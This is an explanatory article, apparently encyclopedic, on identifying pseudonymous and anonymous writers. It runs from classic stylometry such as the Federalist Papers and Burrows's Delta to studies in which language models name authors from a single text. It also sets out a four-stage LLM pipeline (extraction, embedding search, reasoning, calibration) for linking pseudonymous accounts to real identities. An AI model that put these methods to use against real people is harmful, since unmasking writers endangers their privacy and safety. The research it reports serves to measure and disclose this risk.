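# Language models and the unmasking of pseudonymous authors through writing style

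## What is authorship attribution, and what could it do before language models?

Authorship attribution is the task of working out who wrote a text from the text itself. Historians and literary scholars have long done this for unsigned essays and plays of disputed authorship, and forensic linguists for wills and threatening letters. Since the 1960s, much of this work has used stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are also good at attribution, although nobody built them for it. This puts people who write online under pseudonyms at greater risk of being identified. How much greater depends on what the older methods could do and how much effort they took.

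### Terms

An anonymous text, such as a referee's report on a journal article, has no name attached. A pseudonymous author writes under a stable name that isn't publicly linked to their legal identity, as a blogger might for ten years. The name hides who they are, but it also connects a growing body of writing to one author, so one slip exposes them as the author of all of it. Unmasking, or deanonymization, means linking an unsigned or pseudonymous text to a named person or to another account.

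Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a text. Authorship verification is determining only whether two texts have the same author. Account linking is finding which accounts, on one platform or several, belong to the same person. Linking threatens a common precaution, since many people deliberately split their activity among several accounts, as *Are 140 Characters Enough?* (2014), a study of Twitter, points out.

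Most attribution starts from a candidate pool, the set of people or accounts that the investigator searches for a match. If the true author is certain to be in the pool, the pool is closed, and the task is to pick the best fit. Real investigators seldom have that certainty. In open-world attribution there is no pool, and the author may be anyone. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) set language models this task in *Frontier models need only one text*. None of the older work described below attempted it.

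An example with invented figures shows how to score such a system. An investigator has 100 unsigned texts and a candidate pool that includes the writers of 80 of them. The software names somebody for 50 texts, correctly for 40, and abstains on the rest. Its precision, the share of named matches that are correct, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its recall, the share of texts by writers in the pool that it attributes correctly, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the software had to name somebody for every text, it might get 48 right out of 100. That would raise recall to 60% but lower precision to 48%, partly because the pool has no right answer for 20 of the texts. A newspaper about to print a name needs high precision, but somebody drawing up a list of people to watch may accept more false matches in exchange for higher recall.

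### Why style identifies people

The theory behind authorship attribution is that language is a set of choices and writers fall into habits in making them, as the computer scientist Patrick Juola explains in *Rowling and "Galbraith"* (2013). Many of these choices barely affect the meaning, such as whether to write "while" or "whilst", or whether to use semicolons or string clauses together with "and". Writers also differ in their spelling and sentence structure.

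The most useful habits concern function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that hold a sentence together. Everybody uses them constantly, so even a fairly short text contains enough to count. They depend much less on the topic than nouns and verbs do, and writers barely notice them. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, cites an older rule that good evidence of authorship should be frequent, easy to count and "relatively immune from conscious control". Function words meet this rule better than almost any other feature of a text.

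A single habit does little to identify an author. In the blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that the choice between "since" and "because" typically provides less than one bit of information. One bit is enough to cut the list of candidates in half, and picking one person out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. A few dozen fully independent habits might therefore be enough in principle, but habits overlap and short texts give noisy counts, so the software measures hundreds.

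### The Federalist Papers

Authorship attribution made its reputation with a study of essays published under a political pseudonym. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 newspaper essays as "Publius", urging New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison later made conflicting claims to have written 12 of them. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace summarised their work on the dispute in *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963) and followed it with a book, *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964).

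Obvious measurements such as sentence length did not distinguish the two men. Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Content words were unreliable because the rate of a word like "war" depends on whether the essay is about armies or elections. The best single clue they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

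To combine such clues, Mosteller and Wallace used Bayes' theorem, which for two candidates takes this form:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed word count would be under each author. In their illustration, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and a 2,000-word essay contains it four times. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, four uses have a probability of 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did. The word therefore favours Madison by about 10 to 1. A reader who began with even odds ends at about 10 to 1 for Madison, while one who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton still ends at about 100 to 1 for Hamilton. But if the words are roughly independent, their ratios multiply, so thirty words that each modestly favour the same author can outweigh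 nearly any starting opinion.

The analysis attributed all 12 disputed papers to Madison. The odds in his favor were lowest for No. 55, at 80 to 1, and next lowest for No. 56, at 800 to 1. To the statisticians' surprise, common words distinguished the two men better than the rarer "marker" words they had looked for. To guard against overstating the difference, they also ran a simpler analysis in which they chose the words using half of the papers of known authorship and tested them on the other half. The gap between the two men shrank from 6.9 standard deviations in the first half to 4.5 in the second. This simpler analysis slightly favored Hamilton as the author of No. 55.

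Mosteller and Wallace also did not take their largest odds at face value. TIME's 1962 news report *Madison's Avenue* ended with the objection that Hamilton might have written the papers and Madison revised them. Word counts cannot rule this out, but Mosteller and Wallace thought it unlikely because Madison would have had to rewrite an enormous amount to bring so many word rates into line with his own.

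There were only two possible authors, and the investigators had roughly 94,000 words by one and 114,000 by the other, which is about as good as they could hope for. Even so, according to TIME, the proof took three years and one of the fastest computers of the day.

### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows published a method in 2002 that needs no probability model and handles many candidates at once. It is still one of the standard tools. Take the n most frequent words in a collection of texts by various authors. For each word i, find its average rate μᵢ across the authors and its standard deviation σᵢ, a measure of how much the authors differ. Then convert each rate f into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it departs from the average:

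zᵢ = (fᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the unknown text t and those of a candidate c:

Δ(t, c) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(t) − zᵢ(c)|

The method picks the candidate with the lowest Delta. The example below compares two candidates on three words, using invented figures. Rates are per thousand words.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Unknown text | Candidate A | Candidate B |
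|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 5 | 63 | 66 | 52 |
| but | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| upon | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The unknown text has z-scores of 0.6, −1.0 and −1.0. Candidate A has 1.2, −0.5 and 1.0, so the gaps are 0.6, 0.5 and 2.0, and Delta is 3.1 / 3, or about 1.03. Candidate B has −1.6, 1.0 and −1.2, so the gaps are 2.2, 2.0 and 0.2, and Delta is 4.4 / 3, or about 1.47. A is the better match, although "upon" alone points firmly to B.

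The method depends on dividing by the standard deviation. A difference of one "upon" per thousand words counts for more than a difference of three "the"s, because authors vary much less in their use of "upon". Stein and Argamon (2006) point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that subtracting one z-score from another cancels the average, μᵢ, and leaves the difference in rates divided by σᵢ. For "the" and candidate A, that is (66 − 63) / 5, or 0.6, as before.

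Burrows tested Delta on English Restoration verse, using a collection of 25 poets and the 150 most common words. Of the 32 long poems he tested, half were by poets outside the collection. Hoover (2004), in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, reports that the method identified the right poet for 15 poems and correctly placed another 15 outside the collection. In Hoover's own trials on American novels, Delta was better at suggesting an author than at recognising that the author was not in the collection. In the best runs, it matched 19 of 20 books to the right author out of 22, but some novels by authors in the collection scored worse than novels by outsiders.

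Delta always finds a closest candidate, the one with the lowest score, even when the margin is tiny. In a tutorial for historians, Laramée (2018) ran Delta on *Federalist* No. 64 using the frequencies of 30 words. Scholars agree that Jay wrote this essay because a draft turned up among his papers. Jay did get the lowest score, 1.535, but the group of essays disputed between Hamilton and Madison scored 1.537.

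### A hundred thousand blogs

A method that can only pick an author from two suspects, or from 25, is no threat to a blogger who could be anyone. Researchers had seldom worked with more than a few hundred authors before Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) used 100,000 blogs in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*.

The researchers removed a few posts, typically three, from one blog, treated them as anonymous, and had software rank all the blogs as possible sources. The software reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of capitalised words, the rates of function words and measures of sentence structure. The researchers left out topic words to make sure they were testing style. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, to tell the authors apart.

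The top guess was right in about 20% of cases, where blind guessing would succeed once in 100,000 tries. In about 35% the true author was among the top 20, a short enough list for a person to check by hand. More text helped: for authors with 40 to 50 known posts, against an average of 20, accuracy rose to between 30% and 35%. When the software could abstain, precision went from 20% to over 80% and recall only halved. It then stayed silent about most authors, correctly named about 10% of them, and was usually right when it spoke. (The confidence score resembled one from an earlier attack on the Netflix Prize film ratings.)

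Those figures come from matching posts to the blog they were taken from. A cautious person is more likely to keep a cookery blog under one name and a political blog under another. To test that case, the researchers found about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on a public Google profile, and searched for each blog's partner among all the others. Accuracy fell to about 12%. With abstention, precision rose above 50%, but recall again fell by half. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) found the same weakness when they compared blogs, tweets and Reddit comments, where standard methods scored 83.5% within a platform and 34.3% across platforms.

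At their best, the older methods were a real danger to some people, though the risk to most was remote. Narayanan himself wrote that changing one's style by hand appeared to be enough to defeat the attack.

### Trained embeddings

In all of this work a person decided what to count, but in later methods a neural network learned this from the data. Rivera-Soto and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained a network on large collections of text with known authors. The network turns each writing sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space. Training adjusts the network so that samples by the same author move closer together and samples by different authors move apart. After training, the network can also place writers who were not in the training data. This makes it easier to add a candidate than in the blog study, whose classifier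 had to learn every candidate separately. The investigator only has to compute one more embedding and measure distances. However, it is hard to tell which writing habits the numbers reflect.

Neural methods alone did not solve the problem. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models, with no extra training for the task, on mostly short texts in ten languages. Given a query text and 21,808 candidate texts, the best model ranked a text by the same author in its top five for 25.8% of queries, compared with 19.7% for a simple comparison of short runs of letters. Results looked far better for verification, which means judging whether two given texts share an author. The best error rate was 7.6%, measured at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. But a false-match rate of 7.6% across the whole pool would produce about 1,650 wrong texts per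 query, so a tool that verifies pairs well can still be nearly useless for finding one author among many.

### The unmasking of Robert Galbraith

In July 2013 the *Sunday Times* revealed that J. K. Rowling had written the crime novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* under the name Robert Galbraith, supposedly a former soldier. The statistical analysis came late in the newspaper's investigation, though people often cite the case as a triumph of stylometry.

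Rowling's identification began when a partner in a London law firm told a family friend, who posted the secret on Twitter, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer's disclosure to wife's best friend outs J.K. Rowling*. The newspaper then found that the novel had the same publisher, editor and agent as Rowling's previous book, as Business Insider reported. A reporter approached two experts, including Juola, only after the tip. According to PBS's *How Forensic Linguistics Revealed J. K. Rowling's Secret*, she gave him the text of five books: the suspect novel and, for comparison, one each by Rowling, P. D. James, Val McDermid and Ruth Rendell.

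Juola cut *The Cuckoo's Calling* into 11 sections and ran several tests. Mind Hacks' *The mystery of the cuckoo's calling* (2013) quotes his results. On word lengths, six sections were closest to Rowling and five to James. On the 100 most common words, four were closest to Rowling, four to McDermid, and the other three split between James and Rendell. Rowling came first or tied for first on both tests, but six sections to five is weak evidence for naming an author in a newspaper. Juola did not overstate the results. He explained in Scientific American that a complete mismatch could have ruled Rowling out and discredited the tip. The newspaper became certain when Rowling confirmed that the book was hers, as *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same author?* (2024) recounts.

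The investigation needed a suspect, comparison texts and an expert who knew how to use them. Without the leak, nobody would have had a reason to test an obscure crime novel, or to suspect Rowling rather than any other novelist writing in English.

### Practical obscurity

Lawyers call this kind of protection "practical obscurity". In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered criminal records that were technically public but scattered among courthouses and police stations across the country. The court held that this obscurity had value for the people named in the records, and that a single computerised summary would destroy it by making the same facts easier to find.

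Pseudonyms have mostly protected writers because identifying someone by style was difficult, even though the evidence was visible in every post. It took a team of statisticians three years, or seven computer scientists with a collection of 100,000 blogs, or a newspaper with a tip and two academics willing to help. A suspicious employer or a resentful former partner had none of these resources. The protection can also lapse after publication. A writer who judged the risk correctly in 2012 left behind text that anyone can test again with later tools, and Narayanan warned at the time that sensitive material already published anonymously was at risk too.

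## Can a model name the author of a single unsigned text?

Every method in the previous section needed other writing to compare with the unsigned text, whether two men's essays, a collection of blogs or a handful of novels. A language model may need only the unsigned text. A user can paste in a few paragraphs, ask who wrote them, and sometimes get the right name. The model relies on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. It has no web search, list of candidates or writing samples.

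### Recognising a text that nobody has published

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, much of which carries a byline, an author list or a username. A columnist's next word is slightly easier to predict if the model has learned how she argues, what she tends to write about and how she punctuates. Training therefore probably links these traits to her name, even though nobody intended to teach the model to identify people.

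A model can recognise the author of an unsigned text that was not in its training data, as long as other writing by the same person was, much as a regular reader of a newspaper can recognise a favourite columnist in an unsigned piece printed that morning. Keeping a text private is therefore little protection for somebody who has published a lot elsewhere. Tests on well-known texts are weak evidence of this ability, because a model that attributes the first line of *Pride and Prejudice* to Jane Austen may have memorised the line along with her name.

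The big AI companies do not publish their training data, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Desai and colleagues found that a model succeeds far more often with writers it already knows well. They also ran the process in reverse. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 accounts on the discussion site Reddit, with no sample of their writing, and had it write two comments in the style of each. Then they asked the same model who had written the imitations. There were 166 accounts that the model both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, and it named the imitated user at least once for 74 of them. It never did so for the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor had identified. The model had evidently stored something under the familiar usernames that it could use both to write and to recognise. (One model did both jobs, so the experiment does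 not show that the imitations would fool a person.)

With this method, most of the investigator's work is done before the model is asked anything, because training has already processed the archives of many writers. The candidates are the writers the model can recall. Desai and colleagues put the cost of their experiments on human authors at about $2,700 for more than 18,000 texts and several models, or a few cents per answer.

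### Kelsey Piper's drafts

The journalist Kelsey Piper drew wide attention to this ability in April 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, she describes testing chatbots with 125 words from an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television comedy. Claude named her as the most likely author, ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

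That draft was close to her usual work, so she tried other kinds of writing. Claude named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It also named her from a fantasy novel, though that took about 500 words. ChatGPT named her from the film review and the essay. Every guess she reported from Gemini was wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version, had attributed the film review to someone else.

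The model might have used information about the user to name the author. Piper had switched off its memory and used a private mode. She then had a friend repeat the tests on his own computer, and she ran them again through the API, which programs use to query a model without the chat app. The answer stayed the same. These checks were worthwhile, because one reader who tried to reproduce the result kept getting other writers' names, then noticed that many of them came from a list of favourite authors in the reader's own settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Desai and colleagues had a similar problem when Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that this person had written. They ran their attribution tests through the API instead, apart from a few side experiments.

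Another of Piper's readers raised a stronger objection. Piper tries this guessing game on every major new model, and few other people do. If records of those games reached the training data, the model may have learned that a text offered with the question "who wrote this?" is often hers. It would then give her name a high probability before taking the text itself into account.

Some of Piper's own results fit this objection. She gave Claude chat messages by a friend who has published almost nothing, and it failed to name the friend but guessed two other members of the same chat group, one of them Piper. She thinks this happened because friends pick up each other's verbal habits, but a model that names Piper too often would make the same mistake. Distinguishing the two explanations would require giving the model many similar texts by other people and counting how often it wrongly names her.

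The objection does not explain why Opus 4.7 also identified Megan McArdle, another columnist, from her unpublished fiction. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her account of giving the model shorter and shorter passages. It needed 1,441 words of a romance she had begun almost 20 years earlier, and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel.

Piper's test shows that a public chatbot could name a living writer from a short text that had never been online, even in genres she had never published in. A few clear cases are enough to show that this is possible, but not how often it works. Piper chose the passages herself, and writers whom the model fails to recognise have less reason to write a column about it. She and McArdle have also published far more than most people. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, argues that headlines like Piper's reveal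 a danger only to the famous. Piper partly agrees, since the models could not identify her friends who publish little, and she considers such people safe for now. Finding out how far the danger extends would take a large set of texts, chosen in advance and written mostly by people who are not famous.

### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues assembled such a set in the autumn of 2026. They gave 18,677 texts of six kinds to five models: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 4 Argon from Google, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Each model received one text at a time and had to name the author.

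To rule out memorised answers, the researchers chose texts that were either private or very new. The private texts are two sets of peer reviews, the unsigned reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. The larger set contains 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, still had access to these reviews as a former program co-chair of the conference. An ethics board approved the study, and Daumé ran this part alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. The smaller set contains 398 reviews that six people, including four of the researchers, had written for various conferences since 2015.

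The new texts all went online after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5:

- 1,559 peer reviews from 47 journals that publish their reviews, mostly signed, in fields outside AI
- 120 research papers on language processing, posted to arXiv over four days in October
- 206 short stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors, mostly from literary magazines
- 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words, from 32 subreddits, the site's topic forums

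Testing a model only on text published after its release is stricter than using text published after its stated knowledge cutoff, because developers continue to train a model after that cutoff and may use newer text. Only Opus 5.5 fully meets the stricter standard. Fable 5.2 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, but it came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the public texts, so its training could in principle have included some of them. However, Fable 5.2 also beat Opus 5.5 on both private sets, where leaked answers could not have helped.

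The researchers removed bylines, affiliations, email addresses, acknowledgements, reference lists and author biographies. They also dropped Reddit comments that contained the writer's username. They left in-text citations, including self-citations, which are an obvious clue but appear in few of the reviews.

This table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
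|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

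A blind guess without a list of candidate authors would almost never be right, so even the low figures are well above chance. The models rarely refused to answer.

### Peer reviews

The ICML result is the best evidence that a model can identify writers who aren't famous. Few of the 3,342 reviewers would be known outside their field, yet Fable 5.2 named the right person for more than half of the reviews. That count accepts abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Requiring an exact match lowers the figure to 50.1%.

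Machine-learning researchers, however, publish a great deal, most of it free to read online, so the result is much weaker evidence about professions whose members rarely publish. The reviews date from 2020 and the models from 2026, so this is also a case of old text becoming identifiable later.

In the smaller private set, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are senior reviewers' summaries of the other reports on a paper. Meta-reviews tend to be much shorter, and only two of the six contributors had written any, so the gap might partly reflect those two people. Some contributors supplied far more reviews than others, and the overall figure drops from 56% to 49% when each person counts equally. Fable 5.2 named all six at least once.

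Accuracy was much lower on the published journal reviews, partly because AI had apparently written many of them. Pangram, which detects AI-written text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 reviews. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39% of the rest. The reviewers also included many lesser-known researchers. On reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, which tend to recruit prominent experts, Fable 5.2's accuracy was 78%.

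### Papers and stories

A research paper contains more clues than a review, and the task was also easier because naming any one of the paper's authors counted as correct. Accuracy was again much lower for AI writing. Fable 5.2 correctly named an author for 85% of the papers that Pangram classified as fully human, 41% of those classified as mixed and 13% of those classified as AI-written. The 85% is a rough figure because only 34 of the 120 papers were in the fully human group.

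The 32% success rate for stories averages two very different groups of authors. Fable 5.2 identified nearly every established author, including Joyce Carol Oates, whom it recognized from a story *The New Yorker* had published that September. It almost never identified authors with no profile on the book site Goodreads. Fiction therefore fits Mills's argument much better than peer review does.

### Reddit

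Reddit users are the writers in the test most similar to pseudonymous bloggers. Fable 5.2 gave the exact username for 31% of their comments, nearly twice the share for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

Accuracy again varied widely around the average. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in r/cpp, a C++ programming forum, and 50% in r/ProgrammingLanguages, but only 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have trained more heavily on programming forums because their text helps models write code. If so, how easily a person can be identified depends partly on commercial decisions they know nothing about.

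Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. Most users had only one or two comments in the test, while a real account may have hundreds, each giving the model another chance to identify the user. With more comments per user, the share would rise but level off below 100%, because the failures are concentrated among users about whom the model has little information.

The researchers gave Fable 5.2 the same comments five times. Overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. Of the 1,240 comments with five usable answers, the model was right every time on 25.0%, wrong every time on 63.2%, and right only some of the time on 11.8%. Asking again therefore rarely corrects a wrong answer, but it does help show which answers are more likely to be right. When the model couldn't identify the writer, it usually gave a different wrong name on each run. It gave the same name all five times for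 404 comments, and that name was correct for 310 of them (77%).

These figures need two qualifications. First, the comments were not typical of Reddit. The researchers picked forums likely to contain long posts, most of them technical, and a 200-word comment is long for the site.

Second, each comment had appeared under the username that the model was asked to find. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise a pseudonymous writer's work, but it reveals neither a legal name nor a second account. The danger is greater for somebody who posts from a throwaway account and has a well-known main account, but the study did not test that case directly. Its results hint that changing forums makes recognition harder. Of 47 comments by users who had posted nothing in the same subreddit over an earlier 12-month period, Fable 5.2 identified the writer of one and Opus 5.5 identified none. This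 evidence is weak because some of those users may have written little anywhere, but it fits the 2012 blog study, in which accuracy fell when the known writing came from a different blog.

### Choosing among five names

Many journals and conferences use double-blind review, which hides authors' and reviewers' names from each other. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested how well this protects authors from a model given only a paper's title and abstract. They ran two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, offline on their own machines, so neither model could search the web. They analyzed more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, all published after the models' training data ended. They had removed papers with earlier preprints, and a hand check of 200 of the remaining papers found an older public version of only one.

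The main difference from Desai and colleagues' test is that the models ranked five names they were given instead of coming up with one. Exactly one of the five belonged to an author of the paper, so random guessing would put the right person first 20% of the time. Qwen did so for 42% of papers when the other four people worked on related topics, and for 69% when they came from a random mix of fields. Llama scored 40% with related researchers and 37% when the four came from a different database, which seems to have supplied closer matches to the real author.

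Gloire and Mitra describe the models as nearly four times as accurate as 20 graduate researchers, who judged five papers each and ranked the right author first only 11% of the time. But that is well below what guessing would achieve. The researchers also left the right author out of their top four in 39% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Something in the choice of names or in the scoring probably misled them. They may, for example, have favoured names they recognised. Chance is a safer baseline, and the models were about twice as good as guessing.

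The models also identified a paper's most published and least published authors almost equally well. That seems to contradict Desai and colleagues, whose models almost never named unfamiliar authors. The list of candidates may explain the difference. A model that has never encountered a junior researcher can still pick that person by ruling out four others whose work doesn't fit. Without a list, it has to recall the name, which it can't do if it never learned it.

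In a pilot, Gloire and Mitra tried asking for names without a list. The models often named people who were not in the data or gave incomplete answers, so the researchers dropped that version. Picking one person out of five takes only about 2.3 bits of information, far less than picking one out of everybody a model can recall. Qwen's 42% and Fable 5.2's 46% on papers are therefore very different achievements, although Fable 5.2 had the full text and could name any of the authors. Open-weight models may also still lag well behind at recalling names. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about two years newer than Qwen2.5, scored 7.6% on the same papers as Fable 5.2.

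A list of five candidates is still realistic for a reviewer who already suspects a few colleagues. Gloire and Mitra measured how far a model could shorten such a list by keeping only the top names that together held half of its stated confidence. Qwen's shortlists averaged about two names and included the right author 62% of the time, compared with about 40% for two names picked at random. That accuracy might be enough for a reviewer to act on a grudge or favor a friend.

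## How do models link a pseudonymous account to a person or to another account?

A model can identify someone it learned nothing about in training if an investigator supplies the evidence. The investigator starts with the archive of one account, meaning all of its text that they can obtain, and a candidate pool of other accounts or named people. The software then looks for the candidate who fits best. The method in the previous section relies on recall, so it works best on writers who have published a lot, but matching can work on little-known people if they have left similar traces in two places.

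Privacy researchers did this with tables of data long before language models existed, and the newest methods for text still follow the same plan.

### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a million-dollar contest to better predict what people would like. It removed the subscribers' names but left the films, star ratings and dates. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) worked out how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find their record.

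The outsider might be an office colleague who has heard the subscriber talk about a few films. The attack compares those films with every record and gives each record a score:

score = Σ wᵢ × (closeness of the ratings + closeness of the dates)

wᵢ = 1 / log nᵢ

The sum runs over the films the outsider knows about, and nᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated film i. Films with fewer raters therefore count for more, and one with 100 raters has two and a half times the weight of one with 100,000. Unlike Burrows's Delta, the attack then names nobody if the gap between the best score and the second best is under 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

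Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were accurate to within three days. When the researchers deleted the target's record and reran the attack, the rule for abstaining usually led it to correctly report no match.

In those tests, the outsider's knowledge came from the dataset itself. The researchers also tried real outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Two of these users each matched a Netflix record, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations, while nearly everyone else's gap was 2 or less. The researchers could not confirm the two matches and offered them only as a proof of concept.

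A language model can now carry out the same attack without a formula. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that can take a series of actions such as running code, giving them only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. Given two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right record in a pool of 1,000 subscribers 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With four or more ratings, both models and the original method exceeded 90%.

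### Why text was harder

Forum posts are free text, with no columns for such an attack to compare. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might identify a person, and two accounts may state the same fact in different words. Most posts also reveal little about their author.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had a language model read accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and fill in a table with 332 yes-or-no columns for details such as employers, cities and programming languages. A Netflix-style attack then compared these columns with the same ones for profiles on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The attack ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people, and it could rarely identify which of its matches were correct. A table evidently captures this kind of evidence poorly, even when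 a model fills it in, probably because the most revealing details about a person don't fit any of the columns.

### Four stages

Lermen and colleagues followed the plan of the Netflix attack but used language models to apply it to ordinary text. An invented example shows how their method works. One woman posts as Kit on a cooking forum and as Ninefold on a forum for people learning Welsh, and she has never linked the two accounts.

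In the extraction step, a model condenses what an account's posts reveal about the writer into a short profile. Kit's profile describes a hospital pharmacist who works nights, keeps quail, grew up in Tasmania and lives in Cardiff. Ninefold's describes an Australian who dispenses medicines on late shifts, has small birds that lay speckled eggs, and moved to Wales. The profile's contents depend on the task. The researchers extracted biographies to match people with LinkedIn pages, and lists of films with ratings and dates for film forums.

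The later stages can't use anything the profile leaves out, and some of what it includes is guesswork. Few people on a film forum rate films with stars, so the model has to infer a rating from the tone of a comment. In one experiment, the model refused to summarise 83 users because of what they had written. A bigger limit is that the posts may reveal too little about their author. If Kit wrote only about oven temperatures, her profile would fit thousands of people.

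The search step turns each profile into an embedding, or position in space, and shortlists the 15 or 100 candidates nearest to the query, the account that the investigator wants to match. Unlike the embeddings in the first section, which group texts by author, these come from general-purpose models that group texts by meaning, so "keeps quail" lands near "small birds that lay speckled eggs" although the phrases share no words.

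Comparing embeddings is fast enough to cover a very large pool, but it is imprecise. In one experiment, the nearest candidate was the correct match for only about 60% of users, and the correct match was among the nearest 15 for about 80%. The later stages use only this shortlist, so they could not match the remaining 20%.

In the reasoning stage, a model compares the query's profile with the shortlist and picks the best match. In two of the three experiments, a stronger model then checked the chosen pair. Ninefold might come fourth on Kit's shortlist, behind a Tasmanian pharmacist who keeps hens. A model that reads the profiles closely can rule out the pharmacist, who has never left Hobart, because Kit lives in Cardiff. This stage fails if the right candidate isn't on the shortlist, and it can fail if a stranger shares several unusual traits with the query.

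In the calibration step, the system scores each proposed match and abstains if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is the similarity of the two embeddings, but it works badly. Lermen and colleagues mixed about 5,000 users who had a match in the pool with about 5,000 who had none, and ranked them all by similarity to their nearest candidate. The ranking separated the two groups barely better than chance.

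Another option is to have the checking model state its confidence as a number. The researchers also tried a tournament in which the contestants are proposed matches. A model sees two of them, perhaps Kit with Ninefold and a pair of football fans who both live in London, and judges which is more plausible. Contestants then meet others with similar ratings, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the results into a rating r for each match:

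probability that match i beats match j = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

A match rated one point above another should win a comparison between the two about 73% of the time. The researchers ranked roughly 5,000 matches using 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each. Comparing every pair would have taken more than 12 million comparisons.

The tournament needs a large batch of queries, so it can't help someone looking for one person. Even with a large batch, it can do worse than the checking model's own confidence scores. In the film experiment, its recall at 90% precision was less than half of what those scores achieved, perhaps because a much weaker model judged the tournament.

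### Three experiments

Lermen and colleagues tested this pipeline on three sets of accounts for which they knew the right answers.

The first experiment simulates someone who knows a person's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account. The task was to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to an account in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The researchers knew the true pairs because these users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their Hacker News biographies. A model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

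The second used 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in 2024 in r/movies, the largest film forum, and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as r/horror. The researchers treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts and tried to match them using only what the user had said about films. The two sets had an average of 2.5 films in common, and for 48% of users they had just one.

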